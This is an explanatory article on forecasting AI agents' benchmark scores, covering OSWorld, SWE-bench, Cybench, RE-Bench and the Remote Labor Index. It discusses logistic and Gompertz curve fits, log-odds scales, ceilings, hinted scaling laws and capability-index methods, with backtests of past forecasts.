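# Forecasting AI agents' benchmark scores from current results and investment trends

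## Agent benchmarks and the question a forecast answers

An AI agent is a language model that acts over many steps with tools such as a command-line shell, a web browser or a whole desktop. Researchers compare agents using agentic benchmarks, which are fixed sets of multi-step tasks. Each task has a grader, usually a small program but sometimes a person, that decides whether the agent completed it. The score is usually the percentage of tasks completed. A forecaster tries to predict what that score will be months or years later.

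A typical forecast appeared in April 2025, when the *AI 2027* scenario predicted a score of 65% by the middle of that year on OSWorld, a test of everyday desktop chores such as adding page numbers to a document. OpenAI had already reported 38% for its computer-using agent, but the official results in Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) put OpenAI's model at 31.3% on a corrected version of the test. In the first week of August 2025, the best score on that list was either 43.9%, from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 working alone, or 60.8%, from CoACT-1, a system that wraps extra software around its models. A forecast of the best score is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which kind of system counts.

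AI developers want such forecasts because their own safety rules take effect at certain capability levels, and safeguards take time to build. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, has a "Critical" threshold for cyberattack skills. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), the policy requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model, and calls for a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. A company that waits for the finished model's test scores would learn that the model had crossed the threshold only after safeguards were required. OpenAI first placed a model, GPT-6 Astra, at the Critical level on 1 September 2026.

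Governments are interested in these forecasts partly because of jobs. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Tsyvinski, 2026) estimated how exposed US public firms are to AI agents from how their share prices moved with weekly agent use. An increase of one standard deviation in exposure predicted 2.11% lower growth in job postings over the next six months, and the reduction was in non-senior jobs. The estimate relies on share prices, which are an indirect measure, and does not use benchmark scores, but it gives a labour ministry a reason to ask how capable agents will be next year. Safety researchers also have the more practical worry that a good test takes months to build and agents can outgrow it quickly. In twenty months, agents went from solving under a fifth of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, to solving all of it.

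### The vocabulary of scores

A language model needs software around it to click or type. This software, called the scaffold (many sources write "harness"), supplies tools, memory and repeated attempts, and it can greatly affect scores. Help Net Security's *macOS is becoming a proving ground for AI agents* (2026) describes tests on 676 tasks in Apple's desktop system. With a scaffold called OpenClaw, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 73.7% of them on the first try. With only screenshots, mouse and keyboard, it solved 39.2%, compared with 58.4% for GPT-5.4. Most of OpenClaw's advantage came from a library of ready-made recipes for common tasks, and the advantage disappeared on tasks without a recipe.

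Elicitation is the wider effort to get a model's best score through scaffold, prompts and computing budget. It can change scores without a new model, so forecasting next year's score partly means forecasting how much effort people will put into elicitation. R&D World notes that Anthropic raised Claude Opus 4.8's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, from 74.6% to 82.7% by switching scaffolds. The gain was larger on ARC-AGI-3, in which agents have to work out the rules of unfamiliar games. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) gives the model's score as 99.9% when OpenAI's own software preserved its hidden reasoning between calls.

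Most forecasts concern the frontier score, the highest score any system has reached by a given date. Because it is a maximum over all laboratories and scaffolds, it rises when any system beats the previous record and otherwise stays the same.

The human baseline is the score that people get on the same tasks. On OSWorld it is about 72%, from college students who probably had to learn some of the software as they went. GPT-5.4 passed it with 75.0% in March 2026, as Digitalic's *GPT-5.4 supera l'uomo nei task desktop* reports. The baseline is different from the ceiling, which is the highest score attainable in practice. The ceiling is often below 100% because some tasks or graders are faulty. Epoch AI, a research group, found serious errors in about 10% of OSWorld's tasks. A benchmark is saturated when scores are so near the ceiling that it no longer separates systems. What saturation shows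 about a model's abilities depends on the tasks. Epoch AI interprets saturation on OSWorld as meaning that a model can carry out simple, realistic chores in popular open-source software, which is well short of an office job.

### Six benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024, consists of 500 real problem reports from open-source Python projects. For each one, the agent edits the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. Claude Mythos 5 scored 95.5%, according to Anthropic documentation cited by R&D World (2026), which leaves little room for higher scores. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes developers moving to a harder successor with 731 public tasks in four programming languages.

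The XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong published OSWorld in April 2024. It gives the agent a Linux virtual machine and 369 short tasks. Most need fewer than ten clicks or text entries, and the median task took people about two minutes. After outside institutions reported about 300 issues, XLANG Lab released a corrected version, OSWorld-Verified, in July 2025. Later scores generally refer to the corrected version, even when they are labeled just "OSWorld".

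OSWorld 2.0 is a separate and much harder test from the same lab. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) describes 108 workflows that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long as the original OSWorld tasks. In one, the agent files an expense claim from messy receipts while a new email changes the task. Graders check about 27 points per task. The strict score is the share of tasks in which the agent passes every check, and the partial score is the average share of checks it passes. The leaderboard site Steel.dev tracks OSWorld 2.0 results, and thezvi's newsletter post *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* gives newer results for a version 2.1.

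Cybench, which Stanford researchers published in August 2024, collects 40 challenges from hacking competitions. In each, the agent must find and exploit a weakness to recover a secret string. According to Vellum, a software company, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the only model to have solved every challenge when it appeared in April 2026.

RE-Bench, from the evaluation group METR, consists of seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research, such as making a piece of code run faster. The problems have no pass mark, so METR normalises the results. An attempt with raw result *x* scores (*x* − *x*₀)/(*x*₁ − *x*₀), where *x*₀ is the starting code's result and *x*₁ is the result of an expert's reference solution. The starting code therefore scores 0, the reference solution scores 1, and an agent that beats the reference scores above 1.

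Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes a benchmark of 240 paid freelance projects from professionals on Upwork, ranging from 3D models to audio editing, with a median of 11.5 hours of human work. Human reviewers compare each AI deliverable with the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects in which a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good. Human review matters because an AI judge can overrate the work. In a trial described in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, an AI judge put GPT-5.5's automation rate at 17.9%, while human reviewers put it at 6.25%.

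| Benchmark | First frontier score | Latest frontier score | Source of the latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 33.2%, August 2024 | 95.5%, June 2026 | R&D World |
| OSWorld | 12.2%, April 2024 (original tasks) | 90.2%, July 2026 (OSWorld-Verified) | Yutori |
| OSWorld 2.0, strict score | 20.6%, June 2026 | 32.0%, autumn 2026; 55% on version 2.1, November 2026 | Steel.dev; thezvi |
| Cybench | 17.5%, August 2024 | 100%, April 2026 | Vellum |
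| Remote Labor Index | 2.5%, October 2025 | 15.8%, July 2026 | Center for AI Safety |

RE-Bench has no row because METR's first results, in November 2024, had no single headline number. Agents beat human experts when both had two hours per problem and narrowly lost when both had eight. The RLI figure is already a lower bound, because Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, made a further gain that thezvi calls large and important. RLI scores depend on small numbers of projects: 2.5% is six projects out of 240, and 15.8% is thirty-eight.

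### What a question has to fix

Benchmarks can change while keeping the same name, so a forecasting question needs to specify an exact version. Epoch AI found that OSWorld's makers had altered another 10% of the task instructions since the overhaul of July 2025, and XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* site accepts runs on all 369 tasks or on the 361 that do not involve Google Drive. OSWorld 2.0 had two releases, dated 24 June and 8 August 2026, and Steel.dev calls mixing them the main trap in reading the results. OpenAI's figures for the August release cover only an offline subset, and Anthropic modified tasks and grading for the run in which Claude Fable 5.1 reached 41.7% on the strict score. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), which tests a scaffold for long tasks, gives the date of the release it used, and forecasters would benefit from doing the same. They also need to name the metric, because Claude Opus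 4.8's first result on OSWorld 2.0 was 20.6% by the strict score and 54.8% by the partial one.

A closing date can be ambiguous because developers sometimes revise old scores. The table in hugobowne's *Claude Opus 4.6* lists Claude Mythos Preview at 79.6% on OSWorld. By June 2026, R&D World listed the same model at 85.4%. According to its methods note, the newer OSWorld figures reflect a bug fix in a zoom tool and a higher limit on output length. A question about the frontier in April could resolve to either number. Official runs also lag behind releases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out at the end of September 2025, but its verified result is dated 31 October. The question should specify whether the deadline applies to the model's release, the run or the publication of the score, and whether later corrections count.

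Which systems are eligible can matter more than either. On OSWorld-Verified, the gap between the best model working alone and the best scaffolded system was 17 points in August 2025 and about four a year later (86.0% against 90.2%). The number of attempts allowed also matters. Simular's Agent S3, a scaffold running GPT-5, scored 62.6% with one attempt per task and 69.9% when it could pick the best of ten. Whether models with restricted access count can also make a difference. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights, but Fable 5 scored 84.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 against Mythos 5's 88.0%, because safety refusals interrupted 20.9% of Fable 5's trials.

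A forecast also needs to specify the computing budget. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9%, 58.1% and 62.9% on OSWorld-Verified with limits of 15, 50 and 100 steps. Extra steps do not always help, and GPT-5.5 scored 13.0% on OSWorld 2.0 with limits of 150, 300 and 500 steps. The Remote Labor Index limits spending instead. The limit was $30 per project at launch. For the newer models, the Center for AI Safety raised it to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and added a critic agent that sends poor work back for revision. Some of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% must come from these changes, but it is unclear how much because the Center has left a careful study of spending to future work.

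A score also depends on who reports it, which is usually the developer. When the Center for AI Safety tried to reproduce OpenAI's 57.7% for GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Pro, it got 54.7% in OpenAI's own scaffold and 50.5% in a plain terminal. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% in the plain terminal, higher than the 53.4% Anthropic had reported. Reports also differ in how they treat missing tasks. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gave Fable 5's first RLI result as 16.1%, based on the 218 projects that evaluators could assess before the US government restricted access to the model. Counting the missing projects as failures would have lowered the score to 14.6%. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes a similar mismatch in November, when OpenAI compared its model's score on 122 tasks with a rival's on 113. Differences of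 this size can decide a close forecasting question, but they are too small to make up for a twenty-point error.

A question that settles all these details is long, but two people who disagree about AI can look up the answer and agree on who was right. One such question is "What will be the highest strict score on the XLANG Lab's leaderboard on 30 June 2027 for a single model on general sale, over all 108 tasks in the 8 August 2026 release of OSWorld 2.0 and with at most 500 steps?"

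To answer such a question, forecasters work from outputs or inputs. Working from outputs means fitting a curve to past scores and extending it. The scores can come from a single benchmark or be combined into a broader measure, such as a capability index (one number per model, estimated from many benchmarks) or a time horizon (the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes with a stated probability). The inputs are computing power, better algorithms, and RL environments, which are simulated workplaces where developers train agents by rewarding success. Extending outputs requires few assumptions but gives wrong forecasts when the trend changes. Reasoning from inputs can warn of a change, for instance when spending cannot keep growing at its past rate, but it requires knowing how much a given investment raises benchmark scores, which is hard to measure.

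## Extending a benchmark's own scores

Forecasters can extend a benchmark's past records using only its leaderboard, but the forecast depends heavily on the scale and the shape of the curve they choose.

Percentages are a poor scale for extending scores because equal gains in points can mean very different reductions in failures. An agent that goes from 50% to 55% removes a tenth of its failures, while one that goes from 94% to 99% removes five-sixths. Forecasters therefore often convert a score *p*, written as a fraction, into log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the natural logarithm of successes divided by failures. On this scale, 50% is 0, 73% is +1 and 27% is −1. The scale has no top or bottom, so extending a line on it can never produce a forecast above 100% or below 0%.

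The same gain in log-odds can be a large or small gain in percentage points, depending on the starting score. The record score on OSWorld rose by 2.1 in log-odds in 2025. That gain would take an agent from 2% to 14%, from 40% to 84%, or from 90% to 99%. Someone who tracks percentage points can therefore easily mistake the effect of the starting score for a difference in the rate of progress.

### Where the S-curve comes from

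Steady progress in log-odds produces an S-curve in percentages. The usual formula is the logistic,

*p*(*t*) = *U* / (1 + exp(−(*a* + *bt*))),

where *t* is time, *U* is the ceiling, *b* sets the speed and *a* moves the curve earlier or later. Rearranging it gives *p*/(*U* − *p*) = exp(*a* + *bt*), and taking logarithms gives ln(*p*/(*U* − *p*)) = *a* + *bt*. When *U* = 1 the left side is the log-odds, so a forecaster can fit a straight line by ordinary regression and convert its end back into a percentage.

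In percentage points, the curve is steepest at half the ceiling. With *U* = 1, a benchmark at 50% rises about five times as fast as one at 5%. When SWE-bench Verified was at about 72%, it had already passed the steepest part of a logistic with a 100% ceiling, but Epoch AI reports that some forecasters expected it to rise quickly because they thought it had just reached the steep part of its S-curve.

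The curve's shape comes from the spread of task difficulties. If an agent solves every task whose difficulty is below its capability, its score is the share of tasks below that level. Most benchmarks have a few very easy tasks, a few very hard ones and many in between, so as capability rises steadily, the score rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) expresses this as score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*x*)), *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α reflects the spread of its task difficulties. The closer the tasks are in difficulty, the larger α is and the steeper the curve.

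If capability grows by *k* a year, the slope *b* equals α*k*, where α is how strongly the benchmark's score responds to capability. α is higher when a benchmark's tasks are about equally hard, so a fast rise may reflect only that similarity. Because α varies between benchmarks, a forecaster cannot use OSWorld's slope for another test.

The evidence for S-curves is fairly good, but it does not show that they must be symmetrical. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) found that sigmoids, a family of S-curves that includes the logistic, closely approximate the best attainable scores when plotted against the logarithm of training compute. The main exception was a set of hard maths problems, on which newer models beat the fitted boundary more often than expected. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that difficulties on structured tests are roughly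 log-normal, with a long tail of items that few experts can answer. If so, the final gains would take longer than a logistic implies. But this pattern comes from tests of people, and *OSWorld 2.0* reports that tasks people find easy often remain hard for agents.

### OSWorld as it looked in December 2024

Forecasters had very few records to work with. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) listed 12.24% for GPT-4 in April 2024, 22.0% for a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 24.5% for OSCAR, a scaffold running GPT-4o. A year later the record was 72.6%. In log-odds, that is a rise from −1.13 to +0.97, a gain of 2.1.

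Epoch AI reports that the median forecast in a survey taken around New Year was 60%. That is +0.41 in log-odds, so it implied a gain of 1.53, about three-quarters of the actual gain. This forecast roughly continued the existing pace in log-odds. The record had gained 0.84 since April, which is a yearly rate of 1.7 if the period ends in October, when Wang and Liu published *OSCAR* (2024), or 1.3 if it ends in December. The forecast looked bolder in percentage points, because it required a rise of 35.5 points in a year and the record had risen only 12.3 since April.

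The table below shows what different curves would have projected for December 2025. The first two projection columns use the records of 12.24% and 24.5%. The last column adds the 38.1% from OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), which came out on 23 January, three days after the survey closed. Times are in whole months, and the three-record fits use least squares on each curve's own scale. The Gompertz curve, *U* · exp(−exp(−(*a* + *bt*))), is an S-curve that approaches its ceiling more slowly than the logistic does.

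| Curve | Latest record dated October 2024 | Same record dated December 2024 | With the January 2025 record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 53% | 43% | 66% |
| Exponential | 124% | 69% | 146% |
| Gompertz, ceiling 100% | 58% | 46% | 67% |
| Logistic, ceiling 100% | 70% | 54% | 77% |
| Logistic, ceiling 90% | 66% | 52% | 73% |

The logistic curves came closest to 72.6% in the first and last columns. The exponential curve's 69% in the middle column was luck, because that curve passes 100% in April 2026.

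The usual practice, described in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), is to keep a score only if no earlier model did better and fit a curve to the remaining scores. Dating one record two months later lowers the main logistic forecast by 16 points, about as much as changing the curve. Using publication dates is the consistent choice, but it fits the curve to the frontier just after each new record. By an arbitrary closing date, some time has usually passed since the last record, so the frontier tends to be a little below the curve.

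Scores rose in large steps in 2025. In June, *OSWorld-Human* (2025) reported a best success rate of 42.5%, while the three-record logistic curve was at 56%. Refitting the curve with that score would have lowered the December forecast from 77% to 65%. But in early August CoACT-1 reached 60.8%, only three points below the original curve. Individual scores affect the forecast just as much. If OpenAI's score had been the 31.3% that XLANG Lab later measured on the corrected tasks, the three-record forecast would have been 67% instead of 77%.

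### How much the ceiling matters

About 10% of OSWorld's tasks are faulty, so 90% was a natural guess for its ceiling. In the three-record fit, this ceiling lowers the December 2025 forecast only slightly, from 77% to 73%. The gap grows as scores rise, and the July 2026 forecast is 91% without the 90% ceiling and 84% with it.

The official record that month was 90.2%, according to Yutori, which is above the supposed ceiling, so ln(*p*/(*U* − *p*)) is undefined. An error rate is only a rough guide to *U*, because some faulty graders are too generous. One OSWorld task asks the agent to zoom out a little from 260%, and Epoch AI found that the grader accepts even an impractical 10%. The benchmark's makers also keep repairing tasks. For tests that are not scored as a share of tasks, the ceiling can be above 1. On RE-Bench, where 1 is the score of the expert's reference solution, Epoch AI averaged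 the estimated maxima of the seven problems and got 1.82.

Between December 2025 and July 2026, the OSWorld record gained another 1.25 in log-odds, or 2.0 a year. This is close to the previous year's rate of 2.1, which supports a logistic curve with a ceiling near 100%. A Gompertz curve fitted to the same three early records gives 80% for July 2026, ten points too low. The comparison is imperfect because the tasks changed in July 2025 and the records come from different kinds of system. Agent S3 set the December 2025 record of 72.6% by choosing the best of ten attempts, while the best model working alone scored 62.9% at the time.

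### Why early data cannot settle the curve

OSWorld's later scores favour the logistic, but a forecaster could not have known this in early 2025. When a score is far below its ceiling, the 1 in the logistic's denominator hardly matters and the formula reduces to an exponential, *p* ≈ *U* · exp(*a* + *bt*). *U* and *a* appear only as the product *U* · exp(*a*), so a high ceiling with a late start fits as well as a low ceiling with an early one. In the middle of its range the logistic is almost straight, and with a ceiling of 100% it stays within two points of a straight line from 27% to 73%. The scores therefore give little indication of the ceiling until the curve bends, when most of the rise is over.

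Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, compared how well three curves fit the running-maximum scores of five language-model benchmarks. The benchmarks cover general knowledge (MMLU), school and competition maths (GSM8K and MATH), short programs (HumanEval) and graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond). The numbers for each curve are AIC values, which measure misfit and add a penalty for every parameter. Lower values are better, and a difference of less than about 2 means little.

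| Benchmark | Records | Logistic | Gompertz | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7 | 25.9 | 26.1 | 27.0 |
| GSM8K | 10 | 44.3 | 45.0 | 43.5 |
| MATH | 9 | 43.5 | 44.8 | 36.0 |
| HumanEval | 10 | 35.8 | 34.7 | 37.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 8 | 16.7 | 16.8 | 29.6 |

The logistic and Gompertz curves never differ by more than 1.3. The straight line is clearly the best of the three on MATH and clearly the worst on GPQA Diamond, and the three are nearly tied on the other benchmarks. The Gompertz curve does best on HumanEval, but its ceiling there is 104%, which no system can reach.

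Even these results overstate how well the S-curves do, because each has four parameters and the line has two. The standard small-sample correction would add 20 to the AIC of an S-curve fitted to seven records and 3 to that of a line. The straight line would then be well ahead on MMLU, and the logistic would lead by only about 2 on GPQA Diamond.

The same problem underlies a dispute over METR's measurements of the length of tasks that agents can finish. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR fitted a two-parameter exponential to data from 12 frontier models. It rejected more flexible curves because it judged them more likely to overfit than to predict well, and it considered the timing of any plateau essentially impossible to forecast from such data. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) refitted METR's data with sigmoids, got a much smaller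 error, and predicted a plateau in the near future. The smaller error only weakly supports that prediction, because the two curves differ mostly in the years after the last data point.

A logistic curve is a reasonable default for a benchmark with scores between about 10% and 90%. Knowledge of the tasks is a better basis for setting the curve's ceiling than a fit to a handful of scores. Refitting with another ceiling and with a Gompertz curve gives a rough idea of how much the forecast depends on the choice of formula.

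### Scores near zero

New agentic benchmarks often start with scores so low that there is hardly a trend to extend. The first frontier score on the Remote Labor Index was 2.5%, or 6 accepted projects out of 240. A common formula for the uncertainty of such a share is the Wilson interval,

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For *p* = 0.025 and *n* = 240 it runs from 1.2% to 5.3%.

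That interval is narrow in percentage points but wide in log-odds, where it runs from −4.45 to −2.87. Its width of 1.58 is more than the whole year of progress implied by the 60% forecast for OSWorld. An agent with 120 successes out of 240 has an interval of 44% to 56%, which is only 0.50 wide in log-odds. One extra success moves the log-odds by 0.16 at six successes and by less than 0.02 at 120.

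The Wilson interval treats the 240 projects as a random sample of similar work. If a question resolves on the same 240 projects, the relevant noise is how much the score changes when the agent runs again, which is usually smaller than the sampling noise. Developers seldom publish repeated runs, so this variation is rarely known, and most entries on the OSWorld-Verified list come from a single run.

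A score of exactly zero is even worse, because its log-odds are minus infinity. If an agent fails all 240 projects, its true success rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. If several successive models all score zero, there is no slope to extend, even if each came much closer to succeeding than the one before.

A benchmark's floor can also be above zero. Epoch AI notes that about 8% of OSWorld tasks are impossible by design and that the agent is supposed to say so. An agent that declared every task impossible would therefore score about 8%, so part of a low score can come from giving up.

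### Partial credit and pairwise ratings

A finer measure can show progress before the headline score moves. XLANG Lab gave OSWorld 2.0 a partial score because strict grading gives zero both to an agent that achieves nothing and to one that misses only a final check. Claude Opus 4.8's first results, 54.8% partial and 20.6% strict, imply that it earned about 43% of the credit on the tasks it failed. It could therefore improve a lot on those tasks without raising its strict score.

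Turning a partial score into a strict one is difficult, however. If an agent passed each of a task's 27 or so checks independently with the same probability, a strict score of 20.6% would require passing 94% of them, far above the actual 54.8%. Failures must therefore cluster in some tasks, and how they cluster can change from one model to the next. *OSWorld 2.0* also found that strict completion falls towards zero on the longest workflows while partial scores stay high. Although a rising partial score is good evidence that agents are improving, it only weakly indicates when they will start completing whole tasks.

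Pairwise ratings suit work that has no list of checks, such as a design or a video. Reviewers see two agents' attempts at the same project and choose the better one. The forecaster then fits a rating *r* for each agent so that the probability that A beats B is 1/(1 + exp(−(*r*A − *r*B))). This is the same logistic function as before, with another agent in place of the task. If reviewers prefer a new agent's work 75% of the time, its rating is ln 3, or 1.10, above the old one's, even if no client would accept anything from either. The forecaster can therefore measure a trend in ratings while the success rate is still zero. The ratings don't show how far the work is from being acceptable. To estimate that, the forecaster needs either reviewers' comparisons of the agents with professionals or some accepted projects to link ratings with success rates.

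### Hinted scaling laws

Another way to deal with weak models scoring zero is to make the tasks easier until they score above zero, and then work back to the original difficulty. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) uses this method and tests it on GSM8K, the American competition AIME, and part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields.

1. Collect a worked solution to every problem. For AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, a strong model wrote correct solutions, and a model then rewrote them to stop before the final answer.
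2. Choose a hint level *H* between 0 and 1. With truncation, the model being tested sees the first part of the solution, up to the fraction *H*. With masking, it sees the whole length of the solution but with a random 1 − *H* of the words hidden. At *H* = 0 it gets the original problem with no help.
3. Test the smaller models of a family at eleven hint levels, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.
4. Fit one formula to all the results, *p*(*C*, *H*) = max(*F*, *L* + (*A* − *L*) · σ(β₁*C* + β₂*H* + β₃)). *C* is the logarithm of the model's training compute or of its number of parameters. *A* and *L* are the upper and lower limits of the S-curve, and *F* is a floor for models that have not yet begun to climb.
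5. Set *H* to 0 and *C* to the size of the larger model, and read off the forecast. The main version averages the forecasts from truncation and masking.

The method assumes that hints and scale have similar effects. The ratio β₂/β₁ is the amount of scale that one unit of hint can replace. Small models that fail every original problem still differ in how much help they need, and the method uses those differences to estimate the slope that can't be estimated from their zero scores.

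Across the model families and benchmarks in the main tests, the median error fell from 21 percentage points with an ordinary logistic fit to 4.3 with hints. The hinted forecast was better in 17 of 19 comparisons. In the most extreme case, the forecasts used only the two smallest Qwen2.5 models. The largest model in the family scored 12%. The ordinary fit had predicted nearly 100%, while the hinted forecast was off by 3 points.

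A third kind of hint, in which a stronger model influences the choice of each word, worked well over a longer range. It was used to forecast the GSM8K score of a model with 1,000 times the compute of the largest model in the fit. The forecast was within 3 points of the true score, 25.9%, while an ordinary fit to the same models missed by 13 points.

Hints can distinguish between models that all score zero only if better models make better use of them. As a control, van Adrichem and colleagues considered giving models the right answer with probability *H*. A model with true accuracy *p* then scores *H* + (1 − *H*)*p*, so models with zero true accuracy all score *H* and remain indistinguishable.

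In forecasts far beyond the fitted models, truncation and masking are each well off in opposite directions, so their average relies on the errors cancelling. The forecasts that use a stronger model's help need several training runs at most sizes. With the original single runs, their average error was 10.2 points instead of 3.3.

For agents, the method is still a proposal. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest replaying part of a successful run and letting the agent finish from there. On OSWorld 2.0, the agent could start an expense claim with the receipts already sorted. This would require a successful run of every task, which is hardest to get on benchmarks where agents score zero. Testing would also be expensive. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that one attempt at the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attack costs $3,000 to $5,000, so one attempt at each of eleven hint levels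 would cost $33,000 to $55,000 per model.

The formula is also hard to use for a dated forecast, because it predicts accuracy from compute or model size and does not include a date. It works best within a family of models trained the same way, whereas record scores at the frontier come from competing laboratories that keep changing their training methods and scaffolds. A forecaster could replace *C* with release dates and test successive public models with hints, but van Adrichem and colleagues did not try this, and a change in training methods could alter how much progress a given hint corresponds to.

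## Forecasting through a general capability index

A new benchmark has only one or two record scores, which is too few to fit a curve. Forecasters can instead start by forecasting a general measure of the best models' capability, using many models' scores on many tests over several years. They then estimate what score a model with that capability would get on the new benchmark.

The second step doesn't require past scores on the benchmark. If ten existing models of different ages take a new benchmark in the week it appears, their results trace part of the curve that links capability to score. The forecaster can then use the trend in the general measure to estimate when models will reach a given score. Old and weak models are useful even though they never held a record. However, the forecaster has to assume that a single number captures most of what determines a model's score.

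The idea grew out of attempts, reviewed in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, to predict benchmark scores from training compute. In 2020, Lukas Finnveden extrapolated GPT-3's results to larger models. Owen (2024) found that compute predicts the average score over a large collection of tasks but not the score on any one of them. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto's *Observational Scaling Laws* (2024) replaced compute with a measure derived from benchmark scores. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of scores that varies most across models. This sum, called PC-1, accounted for about 80% of the variation in the scores. Their method could predict a new model family's scores only after someone had tested members of that family on several benchmarks, so it was little use for models that did not yet exist.

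### Six methods and a backtest

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, who wrote *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* in February 2025, wanted forecasts for exactly those models. They compared six methods, which combine two inputs with three routes to a score. The input *x* is either a model's release date or the logarithm of its training compute. The direct route fits *p* = σ(*ax* + *b*) to the frontier models, where σ is the logistic function. The other two routes go through an intermediate measure *z*:

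1. Fit a straight line, *z* = *cx* + *d*, to the models that were at the frontier.
2. Fit an S-curve, *p* = σ(*ez* + *f*), to all the models, on the assumption that frontier models follow the same curve as the rest.
3. Put the future date (or compute) into the line, and put the resulting *z* into the S-curve.

The two intermediate measures are PC-1 and the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors see two models' answers and pick the one they prefer. Nearly every public model has an Elo rating, and Elo ratings do not saturate, whereas PC-1 stops rising once models have saturated all the benchmarks in it. But an Elo rating only measures a model relative to the others in the pool.

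Pimpale and colleagues also converted each model's compute into the smallest amount that would have produced the same training loss, because developers often train a small model, which is cheaper to run, on more data than is efficient.

The backtest used 38 models with both Elo ratings and scores on six tests of knowledge, reasoning, maths and instruction-following. Pimpale and colleagues sorted the models by release date into four groups, then used each method to predict each later group after fitting it to all the earlier ones. When they calculated PC-1, they left out the benchmark they were predicting. The table gives the root-mean-square error for frontier models, in percentage points.

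| Intermediate measure | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None (direct) | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Forecasting from release date through PC-1 worked best, but going through Elo instead was too close behind to rank the two with confidence. Adding an intermediate step does not always help, since forecasting from compute through Elo was much worse than using compute alone. The backtest gives little evidence about errors a year ahead, because few models are ever at the frontier and some test windows covered only two months, and none of the six tests involved agents.

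### What happened to the forecasts

For agents, Pimpale and colleagues predicted Elo from release date, then benchmark scores from Elo, because developers had stopped publishing their training compute and many frontier models lacked the benchmark results that PC-1 requires. They made two kinds of forecast. The low-elicitation forecast used 17 models in one simple scaffold with a command shell, a Python shell, a file editor and a limit of 50 messages. The high-elicitation forecast added the best results from public leaderboards. At the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in the simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best public scaffold. For RE-Bench, they had only METR's scores for eight models, which METR had obtained without much elicitation, so they made no high-elicitation forecast for it.

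| Benchmark | January 2026, low elicitation | January 2026, high elicitation | Central date for a strong score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.0 in December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

The dates for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench assume high elicitation.

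The high SWE-bench forecast did well. Claude Opus 4.5, the leading model at the turn of the year, scored 80.9% on its release in November 2025, six points below the forecast. Scores passed 90% in the first half of 2026, close to the central date, and reached 95.5% by June.

The forecast for Cybench was too slow. Claude Mythos Preview solved all 40 challenges in April 2026, eight months before the forecast's central date for a 90% score and at the start of the 95% interval. A score of 66% in January would have meant about 26 challenges solved, leaving 14 to be solved within three months. Pimpale and colleagues had found more uncertainty about delays than about early arrivals, but this result came earlier than the central forecast.

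The RE-Bench forecast is hard to judge because it did not specify how many hours agents and people would get per problem. Its interval for when agents would match the expert reference solution spans almost eight years, so few outcomes could have contradicted it.

The low-elicitation forecasts assumed that using a simple scaffold would still lower a model's SWE-bench score by 33 points in 2026. Later tests suggest a much smaller gap. In the Center for AI Safety's plain-terminal runs on SWE-bench Pro, neither GPT-5.4 nor Claude Opus 4.6 scored more than about seven points below its developer's figure. Newer models seem to need much less help from scaffolds than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. If so, the 54% forecast was far too low, and the forecast date of January 2028 for models with simple scaffolds to reach 90% was far too late.

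Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low, because they had fitted them mostly to models from before OpenAI's o1, the first of the reasoning models, which reason at length before answering. The forecasts were too low for Cybench, but for SWE-bench the high forecast was slightly too high, possibly because it mixed results from simple and elaborate scaffolds. When a curve is fitted to such a mixture, gains from better scaffolds can be mistaken for gains from newer models, and the scaffold gains will slow once there is little left to improve in the best scaffolds.

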